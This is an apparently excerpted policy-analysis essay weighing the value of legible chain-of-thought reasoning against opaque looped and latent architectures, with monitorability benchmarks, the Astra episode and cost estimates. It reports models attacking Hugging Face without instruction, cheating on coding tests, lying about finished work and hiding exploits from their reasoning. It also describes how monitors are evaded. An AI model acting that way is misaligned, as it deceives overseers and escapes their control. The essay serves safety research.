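People disagree about what counts as a layer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare designs by counting simpler operations. They treat the model as a circuit of gates, each taking at most two numbers, and define depth as the number of gates on the longest path through the circuit. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because you add them in pairs and then add the two results. Adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

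Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 levels. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 level), adds them (2) and applies the function (1), for a total of 4 levels. The output takes 3 levels to multiply and add. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, since a shallower circuit might do the same job.

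In a language model, the count restarts at every readable token, so an answer with a long written chain of thought has the same opaque serial depth as a single pass. For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ N × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where N is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers for each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms round up. With 100 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the lists adds only 400, and doubling the text adds 100. Ordinary models can therefore grow enormously without becoming much deeper.

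Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models ranges from 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Sheffield and colleagues allow each gate to do more, and their method gives only about 1,900 for the layers of the smallest Gemma. Depths are therefore comparable only when calculated by the same method. Among open models that write out a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues find none with a depth above 17,000 by their method. The next table gives their estimates for other designs, relative to one ordinary pass.

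| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with written reasoning | 1 |
| Transformer that runs all its layers k times per token | k |
| Mamba and DeltaNet models, which carry a running internal summary | Moderately above 1 |
| Coconut with 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 |
| Looped transformer whose loops share one KV cache | Grows with the length of the text |
| Model that rereads memories stored as numbers | Grows with the chain of memories |

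Looping doesn't by itself make a model unusually deep. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a developer could replace 120 layers with 60 layers run twice and leave the depth about the same. The worry is that the developer could then easily run those 60 layers twenty times.

Depth measures how much hidden sequential work a model could do, not how much it does or how well anyone can read what it writes, so it stays the same even if training turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose to measure capacity so that a developer could calculate depth before training, when changing course is easiest. They also acknowledge some odd results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, scores high because of long chains of very small calculations, which they regard as a flaw in their definition. And if a team of deeply looped agents stopped writing to each other in English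 and exchanged internal numbers instead, the measure would not capture the change.

The result also depends on which steps count as readable. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole passage and revises it over many rounds, passing internal numbers from one round to the next. If those numbers count as unreadable, its depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable ordinary Gemma. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* reports that the numbers could be translated into tokens, and that removing whatever did not translate left performance intact. On that evidence, the depth is about the same as the ordinary Gemma's. The paper adds that being able to read each intermediate state does not mean understanding how the model gets from one to the next. Sheffield and colleagues still class the design as deep, and doubt that such translation will work as well on larger models.

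### The Astra episode

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. This gave outsiders a reason to make this kind of estimate for a leading commercial model.

The reaction was immediate. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network reminded Kahn that in July several OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

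Within hours Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph for its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do little without writing, so Hashim took this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Other OpenAI researchers told critics that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputed The Information's report that the technique might have made the model's thoughts less transparent.

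Some critics changed their minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but he called the clarification great news because the increase in depth seemed minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he did worry about where further looping might lead. Greenblatt was only partly reassured.

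Pachocki's figure is less precise than it sounds, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues found that open models had hardly deepened since GPT-4, and thought OpenAI's models just before Astra were probably about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4 and its predecessor was two-thirds as deep, Astra is three times as deep as its predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think a twofold or threefold increase is possible. Even a doubling would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

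Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, raised a more technical objection to what Pachocki was measuring. A limit on loops per token may not limit the hidden reasoning in a whole answer. Suppose a model runs up to 10 loops per token but, to save memory, its KV cache holds the results of only 5. The sixth loop's results overwrite the first loop's. When the model starts its next token, its first loop can read what the sixth loop produced for the previous one. Each token can then extend a hidden chain by about five loops, so after 1,000 tokens the chain could be about 5,000 loops long. The model would still have to write the tokens, but they could be filler.

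Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that Astra works this way. Baert tested how long a chain of arithmetic OpenAI's models could follow without written reasoning. Astra managed chains about four times as long as the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4. After finding that Astra could guess some answers by statistical shortcuts, Baert designed harder versions, and the lead fell to about three times. That is still more than one would expect from the depth figure alone, but a more capable model may make better use of each layer. The test is therefore stronger evidence against using depth as a stand-in for ability than it is for a shared cache.

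OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's release, reported that monitorability had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers attributed the decline to greater intelligence, not architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also saw no evidence that looping caused it.

Pachocki had promised to share more about Astra's architecture, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, had no section on it. That month, Sheffield and colleagues still had to estimate Astra's depth from press reports and Pachocki's one sentence.

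If OpenAI's account is right, Astra's architecture would be fairly easy to undo, because the model still reasons largely in text and has few loops, and OpenAI had successors ready within three months. R would then be close to its value in the light-looping column above. If the loops share a cache in the way Baert described, OpenAI might have to retrain more, since the model may have learned to rely on hidden chains that run through its whole answer.

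### When small steps add up

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Hashim reported that some people saw any step, however small, that might weaken monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon".

A developer can miss a high reversal cost if it judges each change separately. Suppose it doubles its models' depth five times, ending at 32 times the original. Undoing the latest doubling always costs $280 million, which is under the $500 million threshold. But after five doublings, the last fully legible model is five generations old and customers' agents depend on the new design, so returning to that model costs $2.5 billion. A developer that considered only the cost of undoing the latest step would have approved all five, even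 though it should have refused the change as a whole.

To correct for this, the developer should add to each step's reversal cost the expected cost of reversing the later steps it makes more likely. If the first doubling raises the chance of making the full change by 30 percentage points, the developer should add 30% of the extra $2,220 million, or $666 million, to the $280 million. This brings the first step's effective reversal cost to $946 million, so the developer should wait.

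That result depends heavily on the 30-point increase. If the developer could bind itself enough that the first step raised the chance by only 5 points, the effective cost would be $391 million and the step would pass. A credible limit lowers the effective cost of a small step by making a large one less likely to follow. But the developer can bind only itself, and some of the 30 points may come from rivals who follow its example.

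A useful limit also needs a fixed starting point. A developer that stayed "within a factor of two of GPT-4" could never reach 32 times, but one that stayed "within a factor of two of our last model" could still make all five doublings in the example. OpenAI has not promised to keep to either limit. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it promised not to accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that its models were aligned, but it did not give the limit.

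## Step two: estimate what legible reasoning adds to oversight, and how fast that is fading

Once a developer knows the cost of returning to legible reasoning, it still has to estimate the benefit, which is the harm that overseers prevent only because they can read the reasoning. If a monitor stops 80% of a model's sabotage attempts with access to the reasoning and 75% without it, legibility adds 5 percentage points. A developer that attributed all 80 to legibility would spend far too much to keep it.

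*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Readable reasoning helps with all three, but most measurements concern monitoring.

### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues built a broad set of tests at OpenAI, described in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The set has 13 evaluations across 24 environments, the settings in which the models work, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). To grade a monitor, the researchers had to know what a model did without relying on the monitor or the model's own account, and they had three ways of finding out.

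In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the prompt. For example, a model might answer a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model now tends to choose D, the note must have caused the change, and a good monitor should find signs of its influence. More realistic versions add a patient's guess to medical notes, or tell the model that the user is the person whose behaviour it is judging.

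A process test uses a problem with only a few known routes to the answer. In one problem, the model has to calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three ways to solve it, all using special relativity. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to find one of the three in what the model wrote.

Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program still passes, the model must have cheated. Other tests secretly instruct the model to sabotage OpenAI's code, or break its tools and check whether it admits it couldn't do the job. Outcome-property tests matter most for valuing legibility because most of them involve actual misconduct.

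Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = true-positive rate × true-negative rate.

The true-positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor flags. The true-negative rate is the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. Their product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a monitor that flips a coin, and 1 × 0 = 0 for one that flags everything. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, if a model cheats once in 100 runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but it scores zero on this measure. The score also doesn't depend on how often a model cheats, so the researchers can compare models that cheat at different rates.

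The score is harder to turn into an amount of harm averted. In the intervention tests, it can overstate how well a monitor performs. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the hinted answer 25% of the time by guessing and 85% of the time when it sees the hint. In 100 runs with the hint, the hint must have caused at least 60 of the 85 hinted answers, but nobody can tell which ones the model would have given anyway. The monitor therefore gets a perfect detection score if it flags 60 of the 85. In their example, the model actually follows the hint 80 times, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the real cases and still get a perfect score.

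The score also gives false alarms the same weight as missed cases. If a developer's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of innocent actions would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day to find at most ten real cases. Developers usually adjust a monitor until it raises few false alarms on ordinary traffic, then measure how much it still catches. Guan and colleagues did not do this, and they expect fewer false alarms in practice than in their tests. The useful figure for a valuation is how much harm a monitor catches at a false-alarm rate the developer can tolerate.

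### What reading the reasoning adds

The monitor in most of these tests was GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025. Guan and colleagues tested it with only the monitored model's actions (its tool calls, their results and the final answer) and with only that model's reasoning. Its scores were middling when it saw only the actions and much better when it saw only the reasoning. It usually did best when it saw everything.

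Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. When the reasoning was short, or the monitor saw only actions, monitorability was low enough that Guan and colleagues doubted developers could rely on it for future systems. A developer can sometimes improve monitorability by using a smaller model and letting it think for longer, though this takes more computing. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the answers also helped. So did giving a weak monitor more time to think, especially when it could read the model's reasoning.

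In the outcome-property tests, the monitor missed few real cases except where the model's tools had failed and it only had to lie about having finished. Such a lie needs no planning, so the model doesn't need to write anything down, but elaborate sabotage does require planning. Korbak and colleagues made a similar point in 2025, when they argued that the most severe harms require sophisticated reasoning.

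The share of incidents a monitor catches can be very different from the share of harm it prevents. Suppose a model tells 90 lies that cost $10,000 each and makes 10 attempts at sabotage that would cost $1 million each. A monitor that catches 18 of the lies and 9 of the attempts catches only 27% of the incidents but prevents 84% of the harm ($9.18 million of $10.9 million). Using the first figure would undervalue the monitor by a factor of three.

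These results call for caution because all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading reasoning from other OpenAI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored worst when the monitor read its reasoning but relatively well when the monitor watched its actions. The models are also more than a year old. OpenAI released most of the tests publicly in April 2026 and has added results for several later models to their system cards, so people can at least follow how the scores change.

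### What the text is worth after an incident

Reasoning text can be valuable even if nobody reads it until something goes wrong. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during safety testing. Wildeford pointed out that investigators had few sources besides the models' chains of thought.

A log of actions shows which commands a model ran, but not whether the model misunderstood the limits of its task or knowingly exceeded them. The developer would fix these two problems differently, and if it guesses wrong, the next model may do the same thing.

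Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, went further in *Red Alert* (2026). He wrote that better monitoring might have prevented the breach, and cited OpenAI's own account in support. If he is right, the text could have been worth much more in July had a monitor been able to act on it in time. But one incident is not enough to estimate how often this would happen.

The case does affect how a developer should count the benefits. OpenAI's models attacked another company, so a developer that considers only its own losses will undervalue legibility. The benefits also start during testing, before customers get the model, because the attack happened before release.

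### How quickly the benefit is shrinking

In May 2026 AISI tried to map how oversight might get worse. *Loss of oversight* drew on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. It concluded that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. Its first author, Taylor, personally thought oversight was "not great, not terrible". He said people could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things, often by reading their reasoning, but he thought future problems might be harder.

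By December, AISI had test results from models that developers had given it before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, and Taylor and colleagues wrote that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is no-CoT capability, or what a model can do when it writes no reasoning before it answers. AISI measured it with maths problems graded by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most, while GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes. The increase is nearly three doublings, although both times are estimates. TNW had quoted Ryan Greenblatt in September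 as saying that Astra could apparently "solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head".

This result suggests that the range of harmful acts a model can plan silently is growing, starting with the simplest. It doesn't mean that Astra could plan a 40-minute break-in without writing down its reasoning. A maths problem comes with all the necessary information, whereas an agent attacking a network has to try something, see what happens and then decide what to do next.

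Models also seem to be leaving more out of the reasoning they write. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that Astra wrote the shortest reasoning of the models compared, working through elementary steps internally and writing down only the higher-level ones. When other models received these notes, strong models could use them almost without loss, but weaker ones sometimes failed to produce an answer that the notes already contained. This is a problem for developers who use a cheap model to monitor an expensive one, because the text may be readable in principle but too compressed for the monitor. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that leading models already do some useful reasoning that never appears in the text, even though no one trained them to.

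### Better prediction and silent reasoning

OpenAI has become more pessimistic about monitorability. In the earlier tests, Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose at first and then mostly held steady, with a noticeable dip in the middle of the second run. They concluded that this kind of training did not materially reduce monitorability at that scale.

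In November 2026, Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low, Pachocki and others at OpenAI published a study of the whole process of building a model. It used two indirect measures of monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text should contain. A model with high no-CoT capability has less need to write out its reasoning, and a model with high controllability can more easily write something uninformative.

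| Stage or ingredient | What the OpenAI study found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves no-CoT reasoning |
| Architecture | Some changes improve no-CoT reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase CoT controllability |
| Model-generated training data | Can increase CoT controllability |

The OpenAI researchers describe both measures as imperfect, but their expectation that monitoring will get harder rests on them.

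Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3. Developers have always tried to lower this number, because models that predict text better tend to be better at almost everything else.

It makes sense that they would also be better at reasoning silently, because people often leave out their working when they write. If a web page describes the 14 boxes of pencils, the 57 broken ones and the 9 classes, and then says "so each class gets", a model can predict the next token reliably only if it has already done the sum. Training on such text rewards a model for doing more of the calculation in a single pass.

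In the 5 December forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled the evidence and argued that improvements in perplexity consistently make models more capable without chain-of-thought reasoning. draganover asked all the leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written digest of the post, gives some of the figures, including a check that covered 25 open-weight models. draganover estimates that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that would take a person 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) without visible reasoning. If the trend continues, models will manage hour-long tasks without visible reasoning in 2027.

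These figures are rough. Outsiders can't always switch off a model's reasoning, so the post left out any Claude model that reasoned in more than 10% of its attempts. For the remaining models, it counted any attempt with reasoning as wrong, which could make some look less capable than they are. Models with lower perplexity are usually better in other ways too, so the correlation alone does not prove that better prediction causes the change.

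The most important question for a developer is how much of the decline comes from architecture. OpenAI's researchers attributed Astra's lower monitorability to its greater intelligence. But according to Barlark, Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one no-CoT benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 8 above it on another. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its own trend line, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes the model look less unusual. When Astra is left out, better prediction no longer seems to explain the whole decline. Looping is an obvious candidate for the rest, but OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time.

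A developer can avoid only some of the loss in oversight by refusing an opaque design. Suppose that reading the reasoning currently raises the share of harm averted by 30 percentage points. In two years it might add 20 points under a legible design and 5 under an opaque one. Staying legible would then preserve 15 points, half of what reading the reasoning adds today, while 10 points would be lost under either design.

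### Can models control what they write?

In March 2026 OpenAI had reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about their own reasoning text, which suggested that they might also be bad at hiding things in it. Larger open-weight models were somewhat better at controlling their reasoning, but the advantage levelled off with size. Control declined with more post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and with more time to think. On this evidence, developers could expect longer reasoning to remain a fairly reliable source of information.

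Later findings suggest that expectation was too hopeful. The November study found that reinforcement learning, a major part of post-training, can increase control. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. TNW reported that the fall in monitorability at Astra's release appeared when the model tried to avoid oversight, and AISI found that recent models evaded action-only monitors more often than earlier models did. AISI gave models explicit instructions in its tests of control over the text, and it has no figures for how often they exercise such control in normal use. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

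Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been an exception to the March finding all along. In October, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) pointed out that it had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody had noticed when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A developer that relies on an average across models could therefore be badly wrong about its own model.

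Some of the loss also comes from how developers train their models. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run in which the training put pressure on the reasoning text. The share of the model's exploits of flaws in its task that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of these exploits in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with them in the reasoning fell by 61%. In a similar run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning them at about the same rate. A developer can prevent this loss by not grading the reasoning, so it shouldn't assume the loss would have happened anyway.

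### What could take the place of readable text

If overseers could learn as much from a model's internal numbers as from its reasoning, legible text would add little to oversight. The main tool for reading those numbers is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in them. To build one, researchers collect examples in which they know whether the model did a particular thing, and train the probe to tell the examples where it did from those where it didn't.

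*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how well such tools work on latent reasoning, using versions of a small, one-billion-parameter language model. One version answered immediately, another wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in continuous states like Coconut's. One of the latent versions had learned to match each hidden state to a written step, and had a decoder that could translate the states back into words.

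The researchers then gave the models questions with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably 1020. They were testing whether a monitor could tell when the hint had changed the model's answer. The hints were correct, so the monitor couldn't just look for mistakes. Some models ignored hints at first, so the researchers had to train those models to use them.

The most reliable monitor across both kinds of task and all kinds of reasoning was a probe that read the model's internal numbers as it gave its answer. On maths problems, a monitor that read written reasoning could do as well as the probe, because when the model took its answer from the hint, the working often didn't match. Written reasoning was less useful on common-sense questions. Training a monitor on translations of the latent reasoning closed the gap for maths but not for common-sense questions. Ferreira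 and colleagues concluded that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words.

The accuracy figures may help to explain this. The original model solved 61.9% of the maths problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 25.5% when it answered at once. On the common-sense questions, it did slightly better without writing, at 68.3% compared with 62.9%. Written reasoning helped the monitor most on the task where the model needed it most, as we would expect if the text is informative because the model needs it.

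Latent models could plausibly be easier to interpret than ordinary ones. A latent model may pack its reasoning into a few states at known positions, so researchers would know where to look and could use a decoder to get a first translation. An ordinary model also does a lot of hidden computation, but its fluent text can make people think they have seen all of its reasoning. A developer that moved to latent reasoning would have a strong reason to invest in reading the model's internals, and its methods might reveal things that no model would have written down.

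The reply is that this evidence comes from very favourable conditions. The models were tiny, reasoned for only a few steps and had learned from worked examples that spelled out each step. The researchers also knew exactly what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Ferreira and colleagues' monitors performed worse on new common-sense questions. A probe that detects reliance on hints won't help much if the model starts doing something else, whereas a person reading the model's reasoning may notice something nobody had thought to look for. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) regard this ability as one of the main attractions of readable reasoning.

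The reply seems stronger to me than the case it answers, at least for the largest models, but it doesn't rule out better tools. Barlark reports that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has pointed to monitors that directly inspect a model's internals as a way forward. Developers can use such monitors on legible models too, so a fair comparison would give both designs the best probes available and credit legible reasoning only with what the text adds beyond them.

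### Recovering some of what is lost

Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. The obvious method is to reward a model when a monitor reads it correctly, but earlier attempts had limited and inconsistent results. Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded a model for writing reasoning from which one could predict what it did next. This method needs neither a monitor nor examples of bad behaviour.

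For each prompt, the model makes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. The reward for an attempt is

(1/length of output) × log(P/P̄),

where P is the probability of the output after its own reasoning, and P̄ is the average probability of that output after each of the reasoning texts in the group, including its own. Suppose there are four attempts and one gives the one-token answer D. If D has a probability of 0.4 after its own reasoning and 0.04 after each of the others, P̄ is 0.13 and the reward is log(0.4/0.13), or about 1.1. If D is equally likely after all four texts, the reasoning has revealed nothing about the choice and the reward is zero.

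A model could get high rewards by inventing a private code. To discourage this, the method penalises the model for changing the outputs it produces from a given piece of reasoning, so that the words keep roughly their old meaning. It also concentrates on the least informative reasoning, because reasoning that is already easy to follow needs little improvement.

The researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning a little harder to follow. On a set of hard science questions, its monitorability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their method recovered 56.3% of this loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. It recovered less of the loss on tests further from the training material: 42.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 23.6% on AIME, an American maths competition.

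Another experiment started with a smaller model that rarely mentioned its cheating on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model just to write more raised detection to 3.9%, so longer reasoning explains little of the improvement.

Without the penalty for changing what the reasoning leads to, detection rose to 54.5%, but the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of innocent attempts and the model solved far fewer tasks honestly. This version would still score higher on OpenAI's measure (0.545 × 0.799 = 0.44) than the version with the penalty (0.374 × 0.961 = 0.36). A developer with millions of innocent actions to check would almost certainly choose the version with the penalty, which wrongly flagged only 3.9% of innocent attempts.

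This work gives some reason to think that part of the decline is reversible. But the training mainly changes what a model tends to write. It doesn't stop a model that can reason silently from doing so, so it can't restore the assurance that comes from a model having to write its reasoning down. Even after the training, the monitor in the second experiment missed most of the cheating. However, the method made it easier for probes to predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning had not been degraded, so it may make a developer's other monitors more useful too.

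### Putting a range on the benefit

A developer can now estimate the yearly value of legible reasoning, B, as

B = H × (m₁ − m₀) + I.

H is the harm the developer expects each year that a timely warning could prevent. m₁ is the share of this harm that overseers would avert with a legible design, and m₀ is the share they would avert with an opaque one, using probes, action monitors and any text the model still writes. I is the value of better investigations after incidents. If reading the reasoning after one incident prevents another, the developer should count the harm from the second incident under H or I, but not both.

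The next table shows what the calculation might look like, using invented figures. The evidence above gives some idea of what would put a developer nearer one end of the range or the other.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable harm a year (H) | $100 million | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Share averted with the legible design (m₁) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Share averted with the opaque design (m₀) | 55% | 50% | 40% |
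| Harm averted because of legibility | $5 million | $80 million | $400 million |
| Value of better investigations (I) | $1 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Yearly value of legibility (B) | $6 million | $90 million | $450 million |

The low column suits a developer considering light looping, where the model would still write most of its reasoning, or one with good evidence that probes work on its largest models. The high column suits a design that removes the text altogether and leaves monitors with little except actions. Monitors that saw only actions did poorly in OpenAI's tests. A developer might reasonably start near the middle for a substantial architectural change, but it should keep the whole range, because no published test directly measures the difference between m₁ and m₀ for a leading model.

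H is probably even harder to estimate than the detection rates. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster would add $1 billion to H, as much as its entire value in the high column. If most of the expected harm comes from such disasters, the developer should base m₁ and m₀ on how well monitors catch elaborate plans, and give little weight to how well they catch ordinary lies.

The developer also needs a separate estimate for each future year, since a benefit that is about to disappear is worth less to preserve. In the middle column, legibility raises the share of harm averted by 20 points. If that fell to 15 points next year and 10 the year after, with everything else unchanged, B would fall from $90 million to $70 million and then $50 million. The increase from 6 to 40 minutes in AISI's maths tests doesn't give a rate of decline, because solving problems silently is only one factor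 in monitoring. The developer could estimate the rate better by training two similar models, one of each design, and running the same monitoring tests on both with and without their reasoning. Repeating this for each new generation would show how much of the benefit remained, and how much of the decline the developer could have avoided by keeping the legible design.

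## Step three: estimate the capability given up

A developer that keeps its models' reasoning legible gives up whatever an opaque design would have done better. In step one, c was the value of that advantage over the waiting period, and the $100 million figure was invented. To estimate c, the developer has to compare its best legible design with the best opaque one, and the result depends heavily on which factors it holds equal.

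### What to hold equal

A developer short of chips for training will want to compare the two designs at equal training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. A developer with hundreds of millions of users may care more about serving cost, the money it spends answering their requests. The users notice response time. These comparisons can give different results because a looped model stores few parameters but uses them repeatedly, so it needs little memory but a lot of calculation.

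In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026), a model with 410 million parameters that ran its middle layers four times predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million. Looping therefore looks like a success when models of equal size are compared, but the looped model took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, which would have predicted text better. In the paper's fitted formula, running a block of layers r times is equivalent to having about r^0.46 separate blocks, so four passes use four times as much compute as one but match only 1.9 separate blocks.

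Comparing models by training compute can also give a different result from comparing them by serving cost. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models at Meta with equal training compute. Such models contain many small sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. One model was ordinary, and the other was a looped model less than half its size that could run different numbers of passes after training.

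| | Ordinary model | Looped, 3 passes | Looped, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 2.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Calculation per token when serving | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Average of two reasoning tests | 36.4 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| Trivia questions | 39.8 | 25.6 | 27.0 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 50.2 | 46.0 | 46.9 |

With five passes, the looped model matched the ordinary one on reasoning, but each token took 1.8 times as much computation. At roughly equal serving cost, it was slightly worse at reasoning and much worse overall. It was especially poor at trivia, presumably because storing facts takes parameters and the looped model had fewer.

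Response time can favour looping even when the other comparisons don't. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes MobileLLM, a small model with 30 layers. Running each layer twice on an iPhone 13 raised the time per run only from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds, while a model with 60 separate layers took 29.0. This is probably because a phone spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, and the looped model uses each parameter twice per fetch. Looping would probably save less time in a data centre, which already shares each fetch among many users.

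The estimate also depends on the choice of test. Le and colleagues describe an experiment in which Saunshi and colleagues (2025) compared a looped model, which ran 12 layers twice, with an ordinary model that had 24 separate layers and was trained on the same amount of text. The looped model did better on maths word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting text (a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40). A developer should therefore weight the tests by what its customers use the model for.

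### What latent reasoning has gained

Coconut, from 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, because later latent methods have come closer to written reasoning in accuracy.

In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, two of these later methods solved 55.5% and 56.1% of the maths problems, compared with 61.9% for written reasoning and 25.5% for answering at once. Latent reasoning therefore achieved a little over four-fifths of the accuracy gain from written reasoning, in fewer steps. On common-sense questions, the latent versions scored 66.4% and 64.4%, slightly better than written reasoning but worse than answering at once. A developer with these results would lose no accuracy by staying legible, but would pay for more tokens.

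Some newer results are more favorable to latent reasoning. In *Latent Thought Flow*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report higher accuracy than with written reasoning. Their main figures, 9.5% higher accuracy and 27.2% shorter reasoning, compare their method with other latent methods, so they don't measure what a developer would lose by keeping text. In *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), Le and colleagues describe LLoCoT, which repeatedly refines a fixed set of internal states before answering and is about as accurate as a model trained on written reasoning. They report that it took 11.47 seconds on coding prompts, 24% less than the 15.16 seconds the written version took. It also needed nearly twice the memory and more calculation, so it is probably more expensive to serve.

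Some legible designs may also be better than standard written reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a model that generates short thoughts in natural language while reading the question. It was faster than standard written reasoning on every task tested, and at least as accurate on questions that combine several facts and on tasks that require tracking a changing situation. If this works in large models and developers record the thoughts, they could get much of the speed advantage of latent reasoning without giving up text.

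### What looping has gained

Extra passes improved the 3.5-billion-parameter looped model that Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, but the gains shrank quickly. Le and colleagues report its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, as 58.5% with 8 passes, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. On one graphics card, the model produced 726, 380 and 201 tokens a second respectively. Going from 16 passes to 32 therefore nearly doubled the time per token and raised accuracy by half a percentage point.

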